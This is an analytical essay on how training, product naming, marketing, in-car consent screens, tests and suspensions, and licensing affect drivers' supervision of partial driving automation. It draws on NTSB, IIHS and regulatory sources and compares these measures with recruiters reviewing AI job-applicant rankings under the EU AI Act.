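It is less clear whether Tesla knew. Palo Alto Online's *New documents show man killed in fiery Tesla crash reported problems* (2020) reports that Huang had taken the car to a service centre two weeks earlier because navigation faults had stopped the cruise control from working. The adviser could not reproduce the fault and did not remember whether Huang had mentioned trouble near the barrier.

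During its last period of use before the crash, Autopilot issued two visual alerts and one audible alert about hands-off driving, according to GlobalSpec's *Why did a Tesla veer left before a fatal crash?*. The car detected no hands on the wheel in the last six seconds, and Huang neither braked nor steered away.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates major transport accidents in the United States, attributed the crash to Autopilot's limitations and to Huang's lack of response. In *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation*, the board concluded that he didn't respond because he was distracted, likely by a phone game, and relied too heavily on Autopilot. It also found that the car's ineffective monitoring of the driver contributed to the crash.

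Huang knew what Autopilot might do and where, so ignorance can't explain this crash. That knowledge seems to have helped him on earlier trips, when he caught the error in time, but it was no help when he was not watching. His earlier successes may have reassured him that he would catch it again, although nobody can know that. At the board's meeting, vice chairman Bruce Landsberg attributed such complacency to a system that "almost kind of always works, except when it doesn't" (Beene and Levin, 2020, *Tesla autopilot coupled with cell phone distraction caused fatal crash, says NTSB*).

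A single crash can't show how often knowledge prevents accidents, because drivers who remember a dangerous spot and take over before they reach it never appear in an investigator's files. The same is true of reviewers who know an AI system's recurring error and catch it every time.

### What the BlueCruise drivers understood

Ford's BlueCruise is a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain highways while a camera checks where they are looking. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) examines two crashes from early 2024 in which Ford Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise hit stationary cars at over 70 mph, killing three people in total.

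The Philadelphia crash offers little evidence about training. Investigators could not establish how familiar the driver was with BlueCruise. She was also drunk, with an estimated blood alcohol level around twice the legal limit, and driving at about 72 mph in a 45 mph zone. She was probably using a phone held in her line of sight, and the camera could not distinguish this from watching the road.

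The San Antonio driver was sober and more experienced. He had bought his car new and driven it more than 11,000 miles, and he showed knowledge of the system when he spoke to Ford after the crash. The NTSB concluded that he understood what BlueCruise did and its limits, but had relied on it too much.

The driver had a clear view of the stopped car for about 12 seconds. But he was following directions to a charging station on his car's central screen, and the camera system had alerted him twice for looking away in the 30 seconds before the crash. In the last five seconds, he looked at the road for about one second in total, and his final glance lasted 0.2 seconds. He later told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention to the road, so he may not have realised how little he was looking at it.

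The evidence that he knew the system's limits is weaker than in Huang's case. He declined to speak to investigators, who inferred what he understood from his experience and from Ford's notes of a conversation with him. He may well have known that he had to supervise the car without knowing that, above 65 mph, its adaptive cruise control does not slow for stationary vehicles. Ford designed it that way to avoid sudden braking for things like signs and bridges that the sensors mistake for stopped cars.

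The owner's manual warned that adaptive cruise control was not a collision-avoidance system and told drivers to keep their eyes on the road, but it did not mention the 65 mph restriction. Even a driver who had studied the whole manual could have believed the car would brake. Stating the restriction plainly might give some drivers a reason to look up more often at motorway speeds. It would have helped the San Antonio driver only if it had changed his habits before that night, because he was hardly looking at the road in the last few seconds.

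## Product names and marketing against user education

A driving system's name and marketing are meant to sell cars, and they reach more people than its instructions do. The Virginia Tech experiment showed that training which praises a system can make drivers supervise it less carefully, but some of the praise in that study did not accurately describe the car. An experiment for the AAA Foundation tested whether marketing has a similar effect when every stated fact is correct.

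### One car with two names

Singer and Jenness (2020), in *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*, studied 90 people from the Washington, DC area who had never driven with a Level 2 system. All drove the same Cadillac with Super Cruise, a hands-free system. The researchers covered the logos and gave the system one of two invented names.

Half of the participants learned about "DriveAssist", in training that emphasised the system's limits and the driver's responsibility. The other half learned about "AutonoDrive", in training that emphasised what the system could do and how much work it saved. Within each half, people learned from a booklet, a video or a demonstration on the road. The researchers based both versions on Cadillac's own guide and brochure. Neither version left out important safety information or contained false statements.

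The differences were typical of advertising. The DriveAssist booklet had a photo of a driver with her hands in her lap near the wheel, while the AutonoDrive driver was smiling with her hands behind her head. The narrator of the AutonoDrive video was energetic but read the section on limitations quickly and in a flat voice.

After the training, 88 of the 90 participants correctly answered that they could take their hands and feet off the controls but had to watch the road and be ready to act at all times. The two courses would have looked equally good on a compliance quiz that asked only about the driver's role.

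The groups differed much more in what they expected of the car. Singer and Jenness described eight possible collisions, such as one with a deer walking towards the lane. In all eight, the AutonoDrive group was significantly more confident that the car would avoid the collision by itself, though in most cases it probably wouldn't have. The group was also more confident in seven of 18 other situations, including a tollbooth with a 10 mph limit, where the system would not have slowed down. AutonoDrive participants were more willing to eat, talk on a handheld phone and drive faster than usual while using the system.

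### Behavior on the road

The participants then drove about 31 miles on a fairly quiet highway, using the system for over 90% of the route whatever its name. The main differences were:

| | DriveAssist | AutonoDrive |
|---|---|---|
| Knew after the drive that the system does not respond to vehicles beside the car | 84% | 44% |
| Knew after the drive that it does not respond to vehicles behind | 89% | 69% |
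| Time with both hands away from the wheel | 77% | 88% |
| Time with both feet away from the pedals | 54% | 70% |
| Took more than five seconds to retake the wheel | 6% | 23% |

The differences in hand and foot position were statistically significant, so the marketing affected behavior as well as beliefs. Super Cruise allows hands-free driving, which means the AutonoDrive group wasn't breaking a rule, but its members were less ready to act.

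The evidence on takeovers is weaker. Halfway through the drive, the system reached the edge of its mapped area and handed back control with a flashing light and a beep, but no advance notice. The AutonoDrive group appears slower in the table, but the researchers found no significant difference in their test, which used a four-second limit. A researcher in the front seat told slow drivers to take the wheel, and some may have been waiting for that instruction.

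After about half an hour of smooth driving, the groups differed significantly on only three of the eight collisions. The drive had undone part of the DriveAssist group's more cautious training. That group had become more confident about five of the eight, while the AutonoDrive group's answers hadn't changed significantly. The share of DriveAssist participants who wrongly believed that the car would slow down for a tight curve if its speed was set too high rose from 27% to 62%.

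Experience can correct false beliefs when it includes events that contradict them. In an earlier simulator study by Beggiato and Krems, which Singer and Jenness describe, 51 people read an accurate, incomplete or false description of adaptive cruise control and then used it on three drives over six weeks. Their beliefs gradually became more accurate. Drivers in the AAA Foundation experiment, however, rarely encountered anything that could prove them wrong.

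In another simulator study they cite, by Körber and colleagues, people who had read introductory material that promoted trust in a Level 3 car looked away from the road more than people who had read material that lowered it. The first group also took over more slowly in an emergency and were more likely to crash.

### How much was due to the name?

Singer and Jenness changed the name, pictures, tone and emphasis together, so their experiment can't show how much the name contributed. In the AutonoDrive group, 42% said the name made the system sound more capable than it was, compared with 11% of the DriveAssist group. The researchers suggest that branding may influence even people who recognise it as misleading. That is possible, but the people who overestimated the system may mostly have been among the 58% who didn't say the name exaggerated its abilities.

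The experiment also had no group with neutral materials, so it is unclear whether the AutonoDrive version raised expectations, the DriveAssist version lowered them, or both. Either way, Singer, Tefft and colleagues (2024) rightly conclude in *Driver Expectations of a Partial Driving Automation System*, a journal article on the same experiment, that accurate technical information does not guarantee understanding.

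A survey of drivers came closer to isolating the effect of names. IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019) reports that the institute asked more than 2,000 drivers which activities would be safe while using Level 2 systems. Each driver answered questions about two of five systems, knowing only their names. For "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the others. Six percent thought a nap would be safe with Autopilot, compared with 3% for the other systems.

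Names containing "assist" or "assistant" seem to have led people to expect the driver to be more active. According to slides in IIHS's *MD CAV Driving automation research program* (2022), 37% of respondents thought it was safe to keep a foot away from the pedals with Autopilot, and 37% thought so for Super Cruise. The figure was 30% for ProPilot Assist and 25% for both Traffic Jam Assist and Driving Assistant Plus.

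The survey may have partly measured Autopilot's reputation, since many people would have recognised Tesla's system without being told the brand. Names can also make people too cautious. Super Cruise was the only one of the five systems that did not warn drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, yet at least two-thirds of the people asked about it did not think hands-free driving would be safe.

### What regular users believe

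People who use these systems regularly can judge them from experience as well as by name. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) reports a survey of about 600 regular users, roughly 200 for each of three systems. Among Super Cruise users, 53% said they were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving, compared with 42% for Autopilot and 12% for Nissan's ProPILOT Assist.

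Super Cruise users were the most likely to treat their cars as self-driving, even though "Autopilot" sounded more capable than "Super Cruise" in the earlier survey. What a system lets people do may matter more than its name. Super Cruise allows long periods of hands-free driving, while the other two systems require hands on the wheel almost all the time. Cadillac also advertised hands-free driving, with commercials in which drivers patted their laps and clapped along to a song.

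The owners also differed in that most Super Cruise owners were over 50, and most Super Cruise and Autopilot owners were men, while ProPILOT owners were more evenly split. Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2024) conclude in *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems*, their journal article on the survey, that the system's design appears to contribute to what users believe and do, but they warn that findings about one group of owners may not apply to another.

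These people used the systems routinely, but neither the warnings nor their own experience had given many of them an accurate idea of their role. Still, someone who says they are comfortable treating a car as self-driving may keep paying attention to the road.

### Names that match the lesson

Czupi and Shi (2025), in *Supporting Users' Understanding of Driving Automation Systems*, tested whether a better product name might reinforce user education rather than undermine it. Their 37 participants were employees of Germany's federal road research institute who did not work in automotive engineering.

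All 37 participants first read the institute's explanation of three kinds of driving. In *assisted* mode the human is still the driver, in *automated* mode the human may do other things but must be ready to take over, and in *autonomous* mode the human is a passenger. They then watched videos of dashboard displays for seven systems. Nineteen participants saw descriptive names such as "Assisted Mode", most followed by a short reminder such as "Please supervise and correct". The other 18 saw names in the style of real marketing, such as "Premium Cruise" and "Ultimate Pilot", without reminders.

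The group with descriptive names and reminders correctly identified the human's role 73% of the time, compared with 50% for the other group. The advantage was especially large for a Level 2 system that allowed hands-free driving, the kind of system that most often confused regular users in the American survey. Six of the 19 people in the first group could put all seven names in order of automation, and none of the 18 in the other group could.

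There was less evidence that the names and reminders taught people what they were allowed to do. When asked which activities, such as napping or watching a film, were permitted, the two groups answered correctly 53% and 44% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. Nobody drove a car, and the study can't separate the effect of the names from that of the reminders. More than half of the people who saw the reminders said they had relied on them.

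Part of the benefit may also have come from the training using the same words as the system's name. Someone who has just read that the human drives in assisted mode can easily answer a question about a system called "Assisted Mode". That makes the test easier, but it is also a good reason to use the same words in a product and its training.

### California's case against Tesla

As InsideEVs pointed out, Tesla's website and manuals told owners to keep their hands on the wheel and pay attention while using Autopilot. California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses carmakers and dealers, still argued that Tesla's advertising was misleading.

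According to California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), the department filed accusations against Tesla's licences in November 2023. It objected to the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" for features that did not enable a car to drive itself, and to a claim on Tesla's website that the system could make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat".

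The Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations* (2023) reports that Tesla first defended itself by accusing the DMV of violating its right to free speech. The company also said the DMV had known about its product names since 2014 and 2016 and had implicitly approved them by not acting. These arguments had little to do with what drivers understood.

An administrative law judge heard the case in July 2025 and found against Tesla that November. Electrek's *FSD false advertising case*, which is openly critical of Tesla but quotes the decision, reports that the judge found "Autopilot" ambiguous but thought a reasonable person could believe that the feature did not require their constant, undivided attention. The judge called the name "Full Self-Driving" "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual". Tesla had argued that no reasonable person would take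 that name literally.

The DMV adopted these findings in December 2025 but softened the penalty. The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. The DMV permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the term "Autopilot" before the dealer suspension would begin. Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". On 17 February 2026, the California DMV announced in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would avoid suspension.

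In a complaint dated 13 February, Tesla asked a Los Angeles court to vacate the DMV's order, which it said "wrongfully and baselessly" labelled it a false advertiser (Konnath, 2026, *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser*). This time Tesla based its defence on what it tells customers, arguing that they could not buy or use the features without seeing "clear and repeated statements" that the features did not make the car autonomous, according to *Tesla Sues California DMV Over Self-Driving Ad Dispute* (KFI AM 640, 2026). No court appears to have ruled on the suit yet.

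The AAA Foundation experiment offers some support to both sides. Almost everyone in the AutonoDrive group knew they had to keep watching the road, so clear statements can teach that rule even alongside enthusiastic marketing. But the same people overestimated what the car could do, despite receiving accurate information about its limits. Tesla's statements could therefore be as clear as the company says and still not undo the impression left by the names.

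Tesla also said that "not one single customer came forward" to report a problem, according to KTVU's *Tesla faces possible sales ban in California over 'misleading' Autopilot marketing*. That is weak evidence, because people with a false belief about their car don't know they have anything to complain about. Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse ‘Full Self-Driving’ false advertising ruling* reports that about a third of buyers in a poll presented by Tesla's own expert were at least partly confused by the names.

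Tesla has done better in a separate case brought by customers. In October 2026, a federal appeals court threw out an order that had let Californian buyers sue as a group over Tesla's self-driving claims, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes* reports that the court did so because it lacked proof that all the buyers had seen the same statement about the cars' hardware on Tesla's website. The buyers have asked the full court to reconsider.

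### What the AI Act says about marketing

The AI Act has no general rule against misleading names or advertisements for AI systems. Article 13 covers the instructions for use but not sales material. A vendor could tell recruiters in the instructions to check every ranking while advertising to their employer that the software finds the best candidates by itself.

Advertising affects a vendor's duties under the Act because it helps define a system's *intended purpose*. Article 3(12) defines this as the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, technical documentation, and promotional or sales materials and statements. Providers of high-risk systems must manage the risks of both the intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable misuse. A vendor that advertised its system for hiring without human review would therefore struggle to argue that it couldn't have foreseen employers using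 it that way. The definition has no rule for which prevails when the advertisement and the instructions conflict.

Once Article 26 of the EU AI Act applies, employers must use a high-risk system according to its instructions, whatever the salesperson promised. But the Act does not require employers to correct those promises in training, and a manager who believed them may set a workload that leaves recruiters no time to check the system's output.

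Other EU laws fill part of the gap. The Medical Devices Regulation prohibits names, trademarks and pictures that may mislead users about the purpose, safety or performance of a device, including AI sold as a medical device. Broader advertising rules prohibit misleading claims to consumers and businesses. These rules are harder to apply to an image, such as a photo of a smiling driver with her hands behind her head, than to a name like "Full Self-Driving".

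Employers can also control much of what their staff see and hear about a system, an option car buyers lack. They can leave the vendor's promotional video out of the course and call the output a "suggested order for review" in the training and, where the software allows it, on the screen.

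## Consent screens, tutorials and locks inside the car

A car's software can reach drivers whom manuals and salespeople miss, because every driver must use it to turn on a driver-assistance system. It can also keep the system off until the driver completes a required step, or switch the system off if the driver stops watching the road. Carmakers and regulators have used these capabilities in four main ways.

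| Device | What the driver has to do | What it can teach | Whom it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent screen | Accept a statement | A rule or two | Anyone who won't tap "accept" |
| Tutorial | Watch, read or answer questions | How the system works, its limits and the driver's role | Nobody, unless it is compulsory |
| Test or score | Reach a set mark before the feature unlocks | Little, unless it explains mistakes | People below the mark |
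| Suspension | Stay attentive to keep the feature | That the driver was not attentive enough | People who repeatedly ignore warnings |

Consent screens and tutorials mainly inform drivers, while tests and suspensions mainly restrict their use of a feature. A consent screen also keeps the feature off until the driver accepts, but this restricts little because the driver can accept in a second without reading it.

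A test that asked only about the driver's role would have unlocked the system for nearly everyone in the AAA Foundation's marketing experiment, including the people who overestimated what the car could do.

### Lessons during the drive

Few drivers seek out training. For *Driving with Partial Driving Automation Systems* (AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, 2025), researchers from Virginia Tech and the foundation tried to find training that drivers would use without being told to. They consulted experts and then held four focus groups with people whose cars had Level 2 systems. These owners had learned mostly by trial and error, in the car or with family and friends. They wanted easy-to-use, self-paced training and rejected the idea of a demonstration by someone such as a dealer.

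The researchers then asked drivers to take a 2023 Ford Mustang Mach-E on a 107-mile route and use its Level 2 system. They said they were studying the car, which they called a prototype, and did not tell anyone to use the training materials in it. Half of the drivers could watch a video while parked. The other half got invitations at preset points on the route to play short interactive lessons. Everyone also had a flip-book on the passenger seat.

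More than 80% of drivers offered the interactive lessons completed most or all of them, and the majority appeared to pay attention. Drivers were significantly more likely to report using these lessons than the video or the flip-book. Only 4% of the people in the foundation's survey looked at any of the free online lesson the foundation offered them.

Timing probably explains part of the difference, since accepting an invitation that appears while someone is using the system takes much less effort than following a link at the end of a survey. But the drivers on the road had agreed to spend a couple of hours in an unfamiliar car for a study, so owners on their way to work might well skip the same lessons.

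The study did not test whether the lessons worked. The researchers also chose a route where they expected light traffic and started each lesson on a stretch they considered safe, such as a straight road with no merging vehicles. A carmaker would instead need software that could find such moments on any road, or the lesson could become a dangerous distraction.

There is some evidence that teaching inside the car can improve decisions. Boelhouwer and colleagues found that information from a manual did not help people decide when to take over. They later tested an adaptive digital tutor in a driving simulator. Over three sessions, people had to use the automation when they thought it was safe and turn it off when it wasn't. One group had the tutor during the first session, and the other read a brochure beforehand.

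In the first session, drivers with the tutor used the automation correctly more often and took over better. They also relied on it less in unsuitable situations throughout the experiment, including after the tutoring ended. But by the last session they showed some signs of trusting it too little, so part of the improvement may have been general caution rather than better judgement. The result is still more encouraging than the one for manuals, and it makes sense that people learn a decision better when they get help while making it.

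### Tesla's screens and safety score

Before using Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, a Tesla driver must accept an on-screen statement about keeping their hands on the wheel and staying in control of the car. Everyone who turns the feature on sees it, and almost anyone can understand it. Yet in the IIHS survey, 42% of regular Autopilot users said they were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving. Some may have accepted the statement without reading it, and others may have stopped believing it after the car had driven well for months.

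Tesla later set a harder condition for the test version of Full Self-Driving, its more advanced system. From 2021, owners who wanted it had to earn a high safety score, which Tesla calculated from their driving. The company gradually lowered the required score and dropped the requirement in November 2022, when it opened the software to all North American owners who had paid for it.

The score mostly measured ordinary driving, such as how hard people braked and how closely they followed other cars. One component concerned supervision, because drivers lost points if Autopilot shut off after they ignored its warnings. But no component tested whether a driver knew where the system might fail or could spot a mistake in time. Driving smoothly and supervising a machine are different skills, though careful drivers may also be careful supervisors. A score can even encourage bad decisions, since a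 driver trying to protect it has a reason not to brake hard when they should.

### The 2023 Autopilot recall

Suspension became part of a safety recall in December 2023. NHTSA had investigated Autopilot and found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a role. Tesla then recalled all models with any version of Autopilot, about two million cars in the United States. Tesla wrote in its filing that the system's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse", according to NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024). But Electrek (2024) reports that Tesla did not agree with NHTSA's findings and agreed only to add more warnings and alerts.

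The remedy was a software update that relied much more on alerts and limits than on teaching. Teslarati quotes Tesla's list of changes, which included more prominent visual alerts, a simpler way to turn Autosteer on and off, and additional checks when drivers turned it on or used it away from controlled-access highways. Drivers who repeatedly failed to show that they were paying attention would eventually lose access to Autosteer temporarily.

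The update had reached 98.8% of the recalled cars by the end of 2025 (2,007,492 of 2,031,220), according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). Voluntary lessons are unlikely to reach nearly as large a share of drivers.

It is much less clear whether the remedy worked. On 25 April 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry into that question, citing 20 crashes of updated cars and its own preliminary tests. In those tests, with the car's camera obscured, NHTSA could not find that the update had changed when the warnings began, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024).

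Tesla also told NHTSA that part of the remedy required owners to opt in and that drivers could easily reverse it. Such a safeguard is closer to advice than a constraint, and the drivers who most need it may be the least likely to turn it on. The 98.8% figure counts cars that received the remedy, so it doesn't measure how many drivers turned on the optional part.

The 20 crashes do not prove that the remedy failed. Even if the update had halved the crash rate, there would still be some crashes among two million cars. Judging its effect would require knowing how many miles people drove with Autopilot before and after the update. The camera test is more direct evidence, but it covers only one condition. NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion yet.

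### Training before activation in China

China's mandatory national standard for driver-assistance systems, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, includes rules on user instructions and user training, according to Caixin's *China Sets Safety Requirements for Assisted Driving* (2026). Gasgoo's *China issues safety requirements for combined ADAS systems in intelligent connected vehicles* reports that 70% of new passenger cars in China now have such systems.

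A draft from September 2025, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *智能网联汽车 组合驾驶辅助系统安全要求* (2025), describes in detail how the rules could work, although the final version may differ. Under the draft, a car may not activate the system until it has established two things:

- **The driver has completed training.** The car must check this every time someone starts it, either by biometrics, such as face recognition, or through an account login.
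- **The driver has confirmed reading and understanding the instructions.** Drivers can do this only while the car is stationary, and it takes two separate actions, so that a single accidental tap is not enough. The car must ask again after 30 days at most.

The instructions must be publicly available, for example on the manufacturer's website or the car's screen, and easy for ordinary users to understand. They must cover the driver's responsibilities, the system's abilities and limits, and what to do after a crash.

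Checking the driver rather than the car is better than showing the buyer a one-time screen, because renters and borrowers often use a system that nobody has explained to them. Under the draft, they would have to complete the training first. The login option leaves a gap, because a borrower could drive under the owner's account. The draft would have the instructions explain this risk, for example by advising owners to log out before handing over the car.

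The bigger weakness is that the draft's rules on activation and user information don't mention a test or a pass mark. They list what the instructions must cover but not what the training must achieve, so a carmaker could presumably satisfy them with a video that people play without watching. The confirmation is a consent screen, and drivers who see it every month will probably learn to dismiss it quickly. Carmakers can choose to do more, as XPeng has by requiring owners to watch a tutorial and pass a test before using its navigation-assisted driving system.

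The draft is stricter about inattention. The car must monitor the driver's hands and eyes, and the driver can't turn the monitoring off while the system is active. The system must suspend itself for at least 30 minutes if, for example, the driver ignores warnings until the car stops itself, or receives three escalated warnings within half an hour. The car must then prompt the driver to read the instructions. The reminder is well timed, but it teaches little to a driver who knew the rules and ignored them.

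The draft also sets different compliance checks for the two kinds of requirement. Testers would try the suspension on a track, but they would use the manufacturer's documents to assess compliance with the chapter on user information. They would therefore find out whether the car suspends the system, but not whether users learn anything from the training.

China has also addressed names that contradict the training. A 2025 government guide for manufacturers, *智能网联汽车产品准入、召回及软件在线升级管理与技术指南*, bars names and marketing that suggest a driver-assistance system can drive the car by itself.

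International rules require less of drivers. UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, requires manufacturers to provide free, accessible information about a system's limits and the driver's responsibilities. It also requires driver monitoring, but no training before drivers activate the system. MLex's *China mandates safety rules for driver-assist systems as adoption hits 70%* describes the Chinese standard as stricter than international regulations.

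### How drivers adapt to reminders

Driver monitoring has an advantage over any lesson because it works at the moment attention fails and doesn't depend on the driver's memory. But drivers also learn from the reminders, and they may learn something the designers didn't intend.

In a 2024 study by IIHS, 14 people each drove a Tesla Model 3 for about a month. When Autopilot reminded them to pay attention, they typically responded within about three seconds, usually by nudging the steering wheel. Warnings rarely escalated, and escalated less often as people got used to the system.

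This might mean that the drivers became more attentive, but a driver can nudge the wheel while reading a message. About half of the reminders came when the driver already had a hand on the wheel but wasn't turning it enough for the sensor to detect. IIHS concluded that the reminders changed behavior effectively, but that better safeguards were needed to make the change translate into attentive driving.

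A camera that tracks the driver's eyes is harder to fool, but it has limits too. Some drivers on Volvo's test track hit the obstacle while looking straight at it, and alerts did not stop the BlueCruise driver in San Antonio from going back to his screen. Training may help address these limits. In the Toronto simulator study, every driver had attention alerts, and training focused on the driver's responsibility still reduced long glances.

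There is less evidence on suspensions. They apply only to people who ignore several warnings, so a driver who has learned to respond in three seconds may never get one. The threat of losing the feature may still make people respond faster, but it gives them no reason to do more than the sensor requires. A suspension also helps only if the person then drives more attentively without the system, which seems likely but is an assumption.

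Less obvious features of a system's design can also affect how willing drivers are to act. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) reports a survey of 1,260 regular users of four makes of car. When the driver steers a little within the lane, Ford's and Nissan's systems stay on, while General Motors' and Tesla's stop centring the car, and a Tesla driver has to turn the feature back on.

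Participants watched a video in which their car passed a pickup towing a trailer that was weaving in and out of its lane. Owners whose systems stay on were 48% less likely than the others to say they would pass it hands-free, and 29% more likely to say they would steer to one side of the lane. Alexandra Mueller, who led the study, suggested that drivers may be reluctant to intervene if they have to keep reactivating the system.

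Owners in both groups tended to believe that their system stayed on, so a difference in knowledge probably does not explain their different answers. Hands-free driving is also an unlikely explanation, because each group included one system that allowed it and one that did not. The owners may have differed in other ways, and they were describing what they would do, not what they had done. Still, the finding matters for the design of locks, because some drivers will wait to see whether the car can handle a situation if intervening means losing the feature.

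### The same devices in workplace software

An employer could build all four devices into the software that a recruiter uses to review an AI's ranking of job applicants. In some ways this would be easier than in a car, because the recruiter already logs in under their own name, can stop for a lesson without endangering anyone, and can go back to reading CVs unaided if the employer suspends the ranking.

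A consent screen would be the cheapest option and probably the least useful. It could state one specific rule, for example that recruiters must open an applicant's CV before rejecting them, but people would soon start clicking past a paragraph about the risks of AI.

Short lessons could appear when they are relevant. The first time a recruiter reviews an applicant with a foreign degree, for example, the software could show a past case in which the system misread such a degree and ask the recruiter to find the mistake. The AAA Foundation's study suggests that people may accept lessons delivered this way, and the experiment with the digital tutor suggests that they could improve decisions. Neither study tested office workers, and a recruiter with 200 CVs to review might find the interruptions irritating.

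A test could unlock the ranking only for recruiters who can catch its errors. Suppose the employer plants ten errors in a set of old applications and requires recruiters to find at least eight. Someone who catches 90% of errors on average would pass about 93% of the time, and someone who catches 60% would pass about 17% of the time. But if the weaker recruiter took three versions of the test, their chance of passing at least once would rise to about 42%. The employer would therefore need to limit retakes or require more training between them. It would also have to count the correct rankings that recruiters rejected.

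Passing once is weak evidence that a recruiter will still be paying attention six months later, so the software could also monitor their work. It could issue a reminder when someone approves a long run of rankings without opening a CV, and suspend the ranking if they continue. Recruiters might adapt as Tesla's drivers did, by opening each file and closing it again. Errors planted in their daily work would be harder to get around this way, because recruiters would have to find them. The employer would have to correct the planted errors before they affected a real applicant.

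Staff may also reasonably object to monitoring software that times their every click, and an AI system that monitors and evaluates workers' performance can itself be high-risk under the AI Act. A count of missed errors, which the employer explains in advance and uses to decide who needs help, would be less intrusive than a constant record of everything on the screen.

The employer should also check how much work it takes to disagree with the AI. If accepting a ranking takes one click while changing it requires a written justification and a manager's approval, the software discourages recruiters from making the corrections they are there to make. Asking for a brief reason in both cases would reduce the imbalance.

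## Driver licensing and testing

A government can require every new driver to learn about driver-assistance systems and refuse a licence to anyone who fails a test on them. This is close to the strongest training mandate available for ordinary drivers, since nobody can legally skip it.

### What licensing tests now cover

*Directive (EU) 2025/2205 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which sets rules for driving licences, makes these systems a compulsory topic in the theory test. Learners must answer questions on the systems' advantages, limitations and risks, on how they can affect a driver's awareness, and on what the driver still has to do while they are active. Member states decide the content and form of the questions, so a country could apparently comply with one or two easy ones.

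The directive's practical test for car drivers includes no exercise with driver assistance. A learner may therefore have to know that lane centring can fail where markings are worn, but can pass the test without having to notice such a failure.

In the United States, the states license drivers. Their association, AAMVA, urged them in *Guidelines for Testing Drivers in Vehicles with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2019) to add the technology to their driver's manuals and knowledge tests, because most manuals didn't mention it. For the road test, AAMVA recommended allowing features that may prevent a crash, such as automatic emergency braking, and banning conveniences such as adaptive cruise control. It reasoned that examiners should assess the applicant, not the car. This makes sense for a test of driving, but it means an American can get a licence without an examiner ever seeing them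 supervise automation.

AAMVA acknowledged that the technology was changing faster than tests and examiner training could, and promised to update the guidelines every year. In mid-2026, it still listed the August 2019 edition on its website.

Austroads (2022) gives Australian licensing bodies similar guidance on when to allow these features during a road test. The Netherlands has gone further by adding driver assistance to its practical exam criteria, though its examiners have lacked a standard way to assess how safely a candidate uses it.

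AAMVA's guidelines contain no crash data, and the EU requirement is too new to have had a measurable effect on crashes. The next best evidence is the long and mostly disappointing record of driver education in general.

### Courses for people who already drive

Cochrane, a network that assesses health evidence, reviewed 24 randomised trials of courses for licensed drivers (*Strong evidence that advanced and remedial driver education does not reduce road*). Twenty of the trials were on remedial courses for people with poor driving records. The 15 trials that reported crashes gave a combined relative risk of 0.98 (95% confidence interval 0.96 to 1.01), where 1 would mean no effect.

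If a group of untrained drivers had 1,000 crashes, a similar trained group would have about 980, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 960 to 1,010. Preventing 20 crashes might justify a very cheap course, but the trials were of poor quality and the reviewers found signs of publication bias. Traffic offences fell by about 4%, which the reviewers thought might also be due to bias.

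### The DeKalb County trial

The most ambitious test of courses for new drivers took place in DeKalb County, Georgia, in the late 1970s and early 1980s. NHTSA paid for it after years of argument over weaker studies, according to *Feasibility Study on Evaluating Driver Education Curriculum* (Williams, Preusser and Ledingham, 2009). Researchers identified more than 1,700 driving behaviors, had safety experts rate how much each one mattered, and built a course of over 70 hours around the most important. The course included simulators, a closed track and night driving.

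A trial randomly assigned 16,338 high-school students to a longer driver-education course, to a much shorter one that taught little more than how to pass the licence test, or to no formal course. NHTSA reported evidence that driver education in the trial improved knowledge and skills.

It did not reduce crashes. Roberts and Kwan (2001), in *School-based driver education for the prevention of traffic crashes*, a second Cochrane review, found only three randomised trials that met their criteria, and DeKalb was by far the largest. They reported each trial separately:

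| Trial | Students | Crashed, with a course | Crashed, without | Relative risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeKalb County, US | 16,338 | 27.5% | 26.7% | 1.03 (0.98–1.09) |
| Australia | 779 | 42% | 42% | 1.01 (0.83–1.23) |
| New Zealand | 848 | 16% | 14.5% | 1.10 (0.76–1.59) |

The two smaller trials could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The DeKalb result is much more precise and makes it unlikely that the courses reduced the share of students who crashed by more than about 2%.

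People have argued over the DeKalb data ever since, mainly about whether to count crashes per student or per licensed driver. The trained students had fewer crashes per licensed driver for the first six months. But students decided when to get a licence, so this comparison loses the benefit of random assignment. Williams and colleagues add that the licensed drivers without a course drove more, which would give them more crashes even if they drove equally well. The bare-bones course also did as well as the 70-hour one, which is hard to explain if the teaching was responsible for the difference.

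In *Effectiveness of Novice Driver Education*, Peck (1996) reviewed the reanalyses and concluded that the training had increased teenage accidents. *Learning to Drive Safely* reports a later, more optimistic estimate by Peck that conventional driver education might reduce crashes per licensed driver by 0–5% in the first six to twelve months.

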